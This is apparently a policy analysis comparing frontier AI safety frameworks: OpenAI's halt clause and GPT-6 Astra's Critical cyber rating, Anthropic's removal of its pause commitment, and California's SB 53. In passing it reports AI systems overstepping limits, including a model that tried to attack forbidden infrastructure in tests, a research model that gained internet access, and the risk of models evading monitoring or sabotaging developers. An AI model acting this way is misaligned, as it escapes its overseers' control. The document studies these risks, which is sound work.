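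Astra received the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, it had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. One attack gave an ordinary user account full administrative control, which is close to the severe kind of exploit that Johnston had said the threshold might require. OpenAI had also seen Astra discover and use two zero-days during a benchmark.

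The formal rating meant that the halt clause applied to Astra under any interpretation. OpenAI did not announce a new halt. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks, and that the model's safeguards now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The quoted wording closely follows that of the safeguards duty.

Some of OpenAI's evidence for this claim was fairly strong. In tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the July incident, that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself,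 and a model's restraint in a simulation is limited evidence of what it will do during months of real work. The company also initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections the company had applied to internal work on Astra and similar models, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of its full activity, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework sets no separate test for releasing a Critical model, so OpenAI relied on the same judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient that it applies at High, although a Critical model is more dangerous.

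### Whether OpenAI had a written Critical standard

Section 4.4 had led readers to expect an update before any model reached Critical, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework or a separate Critical standard before it released Astra. On 18 August it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the company's page about the April 2025 version. Nearly four weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote in its post on safety cases for training that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

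OpenAI's posts did include parts of a standard. On 18 August the company wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, such as isolating jobs that run untrusted code and continuously testing its defenses against simulated attacks. On 1 September it added that safeguards for a model like Astra must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

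OpenAI could argue that the August requirements were the specification, and that it had therefore met the exit condition before it restarted the large run. This is a reasonable reading of the clause, which doesn't say how detailed the standard must be. But OpenAI did not make this argument in any of its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. The published requirements also give no measure of success, such as how often safeguards may fail, so it would be hard to show that a particular safeguard fell short of them.

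The clause does not require OpenAI to publish the standard either, so a complete Critical standard may have existed inside the company all along. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* has sections on internal deployment and preparedness, but it came out on the day of the release, six days after the restart, so any standard that first appeared there was not public when work resumed. The halt clause's supposed advantage was that its exit condition could be checked, but in practice outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met it.

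### How much the framework constrained OpenAI

There is a good case that the framework worked. OpenAI had described the dangerous ability in advance, tested for it, and told the public within a day of concluding that it might be present. It strengthened its protections before it was sure that Astra was Critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety for the first time. The company said the new security work had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. It released Astra with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had.

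A partial pause may also have been safer than a complete one. OpenAI needed to train and test Astra to make it respect restrictions, and it moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. A literal halt to "further development" could have stopped that work too. If so, the clause was poorly drafted, and OpenAI acted sensibly by following the clause's purpose.

The opposing case is that the halt had become discretionary. OpenAI decided which activities counted as unsafe, wrote the requirements for resuming them, and judged when it had met those requirements. It restarted the largest run before giving Astra the rating that would have indisputably triggered the halt clause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman described the company's policy as taking action "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. That policy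 depends on the company's judgement, whereas the clause required a halt once a model reached a stated threshold.

Defenders can correctly reply that the framework always left thresholds and safeguards to holistic judgement, but in the halt clause OpenAI had tied its judgement to a fixed consequence. If the company thought a complete halt would be harmful, it could have amended the clause in August to exempt safety work, and explained why.

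The Critical threshold seems to have mattered more than the halt clause. The finding about Astra led to extra monitoring, tighter controls and probably a later release, all of which the safeguards duty would have required anyway. If OpenAI had deleted the halt clause in July, events in August would probably have been much the same. The clause would have made a difference only if OpenAI had sufficient safeguards but no written standard, or if it had counted its doubt about Astra as a trigger. OpenAI never publicly acknowledged having sufficient safeguards without a written standard, and it did not treat its doubt as a trigger.

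### Later changes to OpenAI's safeguards

Soon after the release, OpenAI paused a second time. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The cause was again an incident rather than a finding that a model had crossed a threshold.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before release.

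These changes reduce the company's reliance on capability findings. The framework requires the strongest safeguards during development only once a model has reached Critical or OpenAI forecasts that it will, so a missed or late finding delays those safeguards. A rule that all frontier training must run offline applies regardless of test results, so a mistaken rating can't remove the protection, though OpenAI can still change the rule.

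The November post does not seem to have replaced the halt clause. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the day before the post, OpenAI still assesses models against the Tracked Categories and the Critical level. Unless the rewritten framework changes the wording, a model that reaches Critical in biology or self-improvement will trigger the same kind of halt, which OpenAI can end by specifying safeguards it has not yet built.

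## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the removal of its pause commitment

Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI still had a halt clause when it resumed training Astra that August. Some other changes to Anthropic's policy were harder to notice, because Anthropic edited a footnote or a definition without changing the sentences that relied on it.

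### How a capability finding led to a pause

The old commitment worked through AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, an ASL could mean a class of models or the safeguards for that class. Since version 2.0, from October 2024, the term has meant only safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, divides these into a Deployment Standard, which protects against misuse, and a Security Standard, which protects the model's weights from theft. A finding about a model's abilities could lead to a pause in four steps:

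1. Anthropic tests the model and tries to show that it is unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If Anthropic can't show this, it acts as though the model has crossed the threshold.
2. The threshold determines which standards the model needs.
3. Anthropic must meet those standards before deploying the model, or use interim measures that give the same level of assurance.
4. If it can do neither, it withdraws the model or deletes the weights. It also pauses training of any model at least as capable as the one that needs the ASL-3 Security Standard, until it has met that standard and established that it is sufficient.

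The first step made doubt a trigger, as OpenAI did not do with Astra.

Two thresholds required ASL-3. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed both ASL-3 standards. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic (the AI R&D-4 threshold) needed the Security Standard and a written case explaining how Anthropic had addressed the risk of misaligned goals. Anthropic expected two higher thresholds to require ASL-4, but it had not yet written the ASL-4 standards. It promised only to write them before training or deploying a model that reached those thresholds.

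In the changelog for version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic said it would no longer promise to define evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. This is relevant to the earlier dispute about the missing definition of ASL-4, because Anthropic disclosed the change about two months before it treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model.

The training pause depended only on the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic considered enough for training to continue even if it had not met the Deployment Standard. When Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard in May 2025, it therefore also made the pause easier to avoid or end.

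### The insider exclusion of May 2025

The Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it covers include organized criminals, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the footnote to "internal employees" promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

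Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, kept the same list but changed the footnote. Anthropic now promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The footnote classifies insiders by their access, not their skill. Employees count as sophisticated if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and as basic if they have neither kind of access. Someone who could request access but hasn't done so seems to fit both definitions.

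Version 2.1 covered the threat of a criminal gang bribing an engineer who has standing access to the weights, because the engineer was not working for a state. Version 2.2 excludes this threat, although it still lists "organized cybercrime groups" and "internal employees" as covered attackers. As a result, the standard no longer covers most of the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic's changelog gives a reason for each threshold. The weapons threat involves many people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats all of a model's refusals) is more likely to make that possible than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them barely changes the risk. The AI research threat mostly involves a model sabotaging Anthropic from the inside, which doesn't require stolen weights.

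The argument about weapons is plausible but incomplete, because one insider who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. The small number of potential thieves therefore matters less than how likely any of them is to act. The argument about AI research holds that theft is largely irrelevant to that threat, but if so, it is hard to see why AI R&D-4 ever required a standard against theft.

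Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after the new footnote took effect. An innocent explanation is that staff preparing to certify the standard compared it with the threats it was meant to address and found it too broad. The timing is equally consistent with Anthropic being unable to certify the old standard in time, which would have required interim measures or a delay. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether Anthropic's controls in mid-May already met the version 2.1 footnote.

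Anthropic disclosed the edit on its policy page, describing it as a "minor revision" that amended a footnote. The sentence requiring ASL-3 security did not change, so a reader who checked only that sentence would have missed the edit. If Anthropic had restored the old footnote on 22 May, it would have had to protect against more people.

### What replaced the levels and the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the chain with a table that lists capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans for each, and "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It still uses the ASL names for the protections it already has, but no longer defines future levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps this structure,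 and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

| Duty | What it depended on in version 2.2 | What it depends on in version 3.4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a higher safety level | A capability finding, or failure to rule one out | Nothing, since the policy defines no higher levels | Replaced by recommendations |
| Pause or delay | Missing safeguards | A "highly capable" model and evidence about rivals | Replaced, with a narrower trigger |
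| Security standard | Either of two thresholds for ASL-3, with ASL-4 expected later | A standing plan to maintain ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 kept, ASL-4 left without a trigger |
| Risk reports | A comprehensive assessment of a model | The calendar, every three to six months | Replaced, with fewer conditions |
| External review of risk reports | No such duty, only expert input and an annual check of procedure | A highly capable model and heavy redactions, or a request from a trust | New |
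| Roadmap | No such duty, only periodic updates on plans | Nothing, though Anthropic may change the goals | New |

The plan to maintain ASL-3 protections is weaker than it looks. It appears in the column for Anthropic's own plans, which, according to a footnote, only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. The closest commitment elsewhere in the policy concerns risk reports. Anthropic promises that its practices will match what it has described in a report, or that it will "track and report noteworthy changes", and says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. If the footnote is taken literally, Anthropic could relax a protection as long as it reported the change and had tried to keep risk from rising much.

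The new policy also drops much of the detail in the old Security Standard, including the expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security or closely related tasks. Under its recommendations for AI systems that can automate research, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause catastrophic harm, and controls should extend to the chief executive. This is much stricter than the 2025 footnote, which excluded such insiders, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including concerning behavior by insiders.

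The clearest improvement is in risk reporting. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to produce a report only after a full assessment, and the timing of that assessment depended on how Anthropic measured a model's progress. Under version 3, it must publish a report every three to six months regardless of those measurements. In each report, Anthropic must explain how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk.

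Which unreleased models a report covers still depends on a judgement about their capabilities. In version 3.0, Anthropic had to include an internal model if it posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. By version 3.4, the model's risks have to significantly exceed those of models covered in an earlier report, which can include internal models. A series of small increases in risk might therefore never meet the threshold for inclusion. Anthropic limits this problem by always including models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

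Anthropic must show external reviewers a nearly complete version of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge Anthropic's conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, can also request a review for any reason. The trust therefore doesn't have to wait for Anthropic to find that a model has crossed a threshold.

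Anthropic weakened one check on redactions without editing the clause that relies on it. According to the section on external review, a "large number of employees" will see the unredacted report and can object if the public version hides too much. In version 3.0, those employees were all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises the unredacted report to at least 200 people. Its reason is that some information is too sensitive to share across a growing company, which is fair, but fewer people can now compare the public and unredacted versions.

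The roadmap sets out Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic must maintain the roadmap, but it describes the goals as public targets it will grade itself against rather than "hard commitments". It promises to try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. In July 2026, Anthropic dropped a plan to update Claude's constitution, the public document describing how its models should behave, within 90 days of relevant internal changes. The new wording ties the update to the version most recently used in training. Anthropic had also become skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, though it still planned to finish the first phase of that work.

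Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed its goal for internal red-teaming, or searching for ways around its own safeguards, on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic then removed the goal from the roadmap. The table in version 3.4 still lists the same ability among the plans for models that can automate research. Because the table only summarizes other documents, it is unclear whether Anthropic still has to maintain that ability when such a model arrives.

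### Edits to the definition of a highly capable model

Version 3.4 uses the term "highly capable" in its automatic external review requirement and in two commitments to delay development. Anthropic has changed the term's definition twice since February.

Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this definition with two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second requires that AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, that automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

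Version 3.4 made the second alternative harder to satisfy. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly. Further acceleration previously only had to be possible, but now it must seem likely.

The arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Anthropic measures progress as a multiple, so doubling the rate means squaring the multiple. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was a ninefold gain per year. Without AI tools, progress would now have slowed to a threefold gain, but with them it is still ninefold:

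- Version 3.1 compares progress with the rate expected without AI. Twice that rate is 3 × 3 = 9, so the speed requirement is met.
- Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest earlier rate. Twice that rate is 9 × 9 = 81, so the speed requirement is not met.

Anthropic argues in its changelog that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well continue at a steady pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a sensible reason to change a threshold for runaway progress, but a weaker reason to postpone outside review. A company whose models supply half of its progress might benefit from outside scrutiny even if the total rate is steady.

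The changelog entry doesn't mention external review or the commitments to delay. Change-impact analysis, the software engineering practice of tracing what relies on something before changing it, would have identified both. Anthropic's accounts of the April edit also differ slightly. Anthropic wrote on its policy page that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

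It can be unclear whether an edit makes a commitment stricter or looser. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could give significant help towards a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Now the harm only has to be comparable to COVID-19, but the model has to be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Lowering the level of harm brings in more models and the specialist requirement leaves some out, so the net effect depends on which abilities models develop first.

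### Duties that depend on competitors

Another footnote in version 2.2 already contained an escape clause. If a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

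Version 3 reverses this. In Appendix A, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until it matches their safeguards.

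A rival's recklessness used to be an exit condition. Now evidence that rivals are careful, or far behind, is part of the trigger. The two versions differ most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing:

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2, if safeguards are missing | Version 3.4, with a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| None is close | Restrict or pause | Delay until risk is contained or the lead ends |
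| All close rivals contain the risk | Restrict or pause | Delay until safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival creates serious risk without equivalent safeguards | May lower the required safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Not enough to tell | Restrict or pause | No duty to delay |

Anthropic expects the situation in the last row to be common, writing that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Under a third commitment in the appendix, if a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but wouldn't necessarily delay.

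OpenAI's clause is closer to Anthropic's old footnote. Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but first it must "rigorously confirm" what happened. Three provisos also apply:

- OpenAI must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
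- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Under this clause, OpenAI's duties stay in force when there is doubt about a rival. The third proviso also sets a minimum that Appendix A lacks. Anthropic's competitor commitments don't require it to stay above a careless rival's standard.

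Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards through section 4.2, which has none of these provisos. Under that section, the Safety Advisory Group considers "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's release could therefore make weaker safeguards seem adequate without OpenAI invoking section 4.3 or announcing an adjustment.

Google DeepMind has a looser condition. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presents its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. The framework doesn't specify which rivals count, how much Google could relax its mitigations, or whether Google would tell the public if it did.

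Some of Anthropic's thresholds use a fixed 2023 baseline, so a competitor's powerful new model can't make Anthropic's look less dangerous by comparison. Version 2.2 measured a model's help with weapons against the online resources available in 2023, and version 3.4 compares the weapons specialist's role with what it would be in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

### How two companies could both relax their safeguards

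OpenAI's third proviso prevents the simplest kind of race to the bottom. Suppose companies A and B both have a clause like section 4.3, and their safeguards have strengths a and b on one agreed scale. A can relax its safeguards because of B only if it keeps a > b, and B can relax its safeguards because of A only if it keeps b > a. These conditions can't both hold, so the company with weaker safeguards can never cite the stronger one as a reason to relax its own.

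In practice no such scale exists. A might defend better against jailbreaks while B protects its weights better, and each could sincerely conclude that its own safeguards are stronger overall. A third company with no such clause could also lower the minimum for both.

A different problem arises when two companies with commitments like Appendix A's both have highly capable models and neither is ahead. Each must delay only if it has strong evidence that the other contains the risk. Both must therefore delay if both can demonstrate that they are careful, but if neither can, neither has to delay and no promise is broken, even if both are in fact careful.

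The actual clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI could interact as follows:

1. Anthropic can't tell whether its rivals contain the risk, so Appendix A doesn't require a delay. It releases a highly capable model with weaker safeguards than OpenAI requires.
2. OpenAI confirms this, judges that a small adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and lowers its safeguards to just above Anthropic's.
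3. OpenAI announces the adjustment, as it must. Anthropic now has even less reason to think that all its competitors contain the risk, so its duty to delay moves further away.

Each company would have kept its commitments. Several checks could interrupt the sequence. OpenAI might conclude that the adjustment would increase risk. If Anthropic relied on its competitors to justify going ahead, it would have to discuss them in a risk report, and both its board and the trust would have to approve the report if that argument played a major role. But only OpenAI's clause limits how far a company can go.

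The delay commitments rely on evidence about rivals, so better evidence would help most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. If its competitors did the same and the evaluators could share their conclusions, Anthropic would find it harder to say it didn't know whether its rivals were careful.

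### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic's main reason for version 3 was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also said it had found specific lists of controls too rigid for future models and preferred to ask what argument for safety a developer should be able to make.

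The first reason doesn't fully explain the rewrite, because the old policy's escape clause, a footnote, already covered careless rivals. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the pause commitment and used the clause when a rival forced the choice. In its defense, keeping a commitment that it would probably soon use the clause to escape may have misled people about what it would do, and announcing the change early gave them time to respond.

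The old policy may also have been about to become much more demanding. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was "becoming increasingly difficult", although it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. Crossing it would have had modest consequences, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and published a sabotage risk report for that model anyway. The next research threshold, however, required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. If Anthropic doubted that it could reach that standard in time, it had a practical reason to remove the pause commitment before a model reached that threshold. The dates are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

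Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought the roadmap and risk reports would make Anthropic more transparent, though both still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They hoped other companies would adopt them, but worried that some would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything comparable. They concluded that whether the update does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its rivals react. The policy's delay commitments also depend partly on competitors.

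Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that a company can't know all its red lines in advance, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic couldn't state any. In his view, Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer already decided whether a model was far enough from a threshold and whether safeguards were adequate. If they concluded that the safeguards fell short, the policy required them to restrict deployment and further scaling. Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest on the lack of a similar requirement in version 3.4. They must now explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but outside Appendix A, the policy does not require a pause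 if they conclude that the benefits do not.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. Since version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic has said it would "strongly consider pausing" even when Appendix A doesn't apply. On 30 November 2026, the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

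The announcement is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. The delay applies to the release of models, whereas the old commitment could also stop training. It lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, which is a less definite condition than the written security standard the company had to meet to end a training pause under version 2.2.

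## California's SB 53 and the choice of binding document

Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy eight weeks after a California law, SB 53, began requiring large AI developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. The law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version with reasons. But Anthropic had already named a different document as its framework under the law, so the Responsible Scaling Policy probably fell outside the compliance duty. OpenAI separated its documents in a similar way in May 2026. Much of what SB 53 can enforce therefore depends on which document a company names as its framework.

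### Who the law covers and what it requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

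Only large frontier developers need a framework. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but had $400 million in revenue last year would have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about its releases, but it would not need a framework until its revenue passed the threshold.

A large developer has five main duties:

- It must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use.
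- Before or when it makes a new frontier model available to third parties, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.
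- It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

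The act sets no capability thresholds of its own and requires no particular safeguard, so a company that promises little in its framework has little to comply with.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework.

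Legislators had considered a stronger bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the concessions made to opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

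### The rules for changing a framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and it may weaken a commitment as long as it explains why. The act also leaves open which version binds the company between the day it adopts a change and the day it publishes it.

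In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) points out that the act doesn't define "material modification", and argues that a justification is the wrong thing to require because a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing the commitments it changed. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with what the developers published about each revision. Eight revisions came with some account of the changes but no marked-up copy. In those revisions, readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from the account, and for 30%, the account didn't mention even the general class of commitment.

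The second figure depends heavily on judgement, since it fell from 53% when Zhu rechecked disputed cases, while the first barely changed. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and language models did the other checks. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that SB 53 has helped so far. Readers could not fully identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed after it, but eight revisions are too few to say anything about cause.

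Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. OpenAI and Anthropic have each gone a little beyond the act by promising a changelog for their compliance documents as well as a justification.

### OpenAI's binding document before and after May 2026

The act defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and has no procedure for designating one. In practice, a company chooses its framework by publishing a document and announcing that it is the framework.

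On 28 May 2026, OpenAI designated a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its Frontier AI Framework under the California act. The company says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, including where its practices go beyond legal requirements. When it announced the new document, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

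The law had by then been in force for almost five months. OpenAI does not appear to have stated publicly which document was its framework during that time, but it was most likely the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project relied on that document in February when it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could have ended the argument by replying that the law applied to a different document. Instead, as Nolan reported, it disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant and said it was confident it had complied with the law. The May announcement doesn't mention an earlier compliance document either. This evidence is indirect, and OpenAI may have told state officials something it did not tell the public.

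If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's binding document under SB 53, its legal status changed on 28 May without any edit to its text. Promises that the attorney general could have enforced until then became mainly a matter of company policy, though OpenAI left them on its website and could still intend to keep them all.

Two legal consequences seem to follow, although no court appears to have ruled on either. Replacing one framework with another is arguably a material modification, in which case OpenAI had to give the public a justification. The May announcement explains what the new document is for but doesn't present it as a replacement. A new framework also would not normally excuse an earlier violation, so the February allegation should be judged by whatever document was in force at the time.

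### Four duties compared

OpenAI's two documents overlap a great deal. The Frontier Governance Framework describes Tier 2 and Tier 3 cyber capability much as the Preparedness Framework describes High and Critical. The main differences are in what OpenAI promises to do once a model reaches those levels. The last column below is legal inference from the text of the act and the two documents.

| Duty | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | What SB 53 probably enforces |
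|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment safeguards | Required at High cyber capability for large-scale internal use, though OpenAI reads in a further condition | "Appropriate" mitigations, with none tied to a tier | The general duty only |
| Halt at the top cyber level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified standards | No halt, but no deployment while remaining risk is unacceptable | The limit on deployment |
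| Internal use | Safeguards for large-scale internal use at High, and during development at Critical | Covered "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight | The narrower coverage |
| Definition of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | The broader definition |

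The new document has no counterpart to the disputed sentence about misalignment safeguards. Its loss-of-control tiers describe how well a model can deceive people and evade monitoring, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory and attaches no specific safeguard to any. If the company released a model like GPT-5.3-Codex today, the question under SB 53 would be whether its mitigations were appropriate and the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI would judge both, and a critic would find it much harder to show a violation of that standard than of a requirement to use a named safeguard.

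OpenAI drops the halt clause from the new framework in the same way, writing that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. A strict reader could infer that development must otherwise stop, but OpenAI states a firm consequence only for deployment. Its decision to resume training Astra in August therefore probably raised no question under this part of the act, whatever it meant for the Preparedness Framework.

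OpenAI's new framework may cover internal use more narrowly than the act calls for. The act requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's framework covers only that risk for internal models, and only in some cases. The attorney general could argue that this gap makes the framework noncompliant, which would itself be a violation. OpenAI could answer that the act requires a company to describe its approach but doesn't require the approach to be broad.

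This scope also affects what the state learns from private reports. OpenAI must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but the act doesn't separately specify which assessments it must carry out, so a company that assesses less has less to report. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should give evidence about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models, because these models face little outside oversight. They suggest that the private reports required by laws such as SB 53 could include some of this information.

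OpenAI's new framework covers a broader range of harm than its Preparedness Framework. The threshold for deaths is at least dozens of times lower, and the threshold for damage is hundreds of times lower. The new framework also includes harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election, which is not a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework. The practical difference may be small, because the cyber tiers barely changed and the work on manipulation is still at an early stage.

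Some of the new document's other provisions are useful. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification "may no longer hold", which could help someone notice when a safety decision has lost its basis. Other passages sound like promises but may not be. For example, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it doesn't commit to doing so again.

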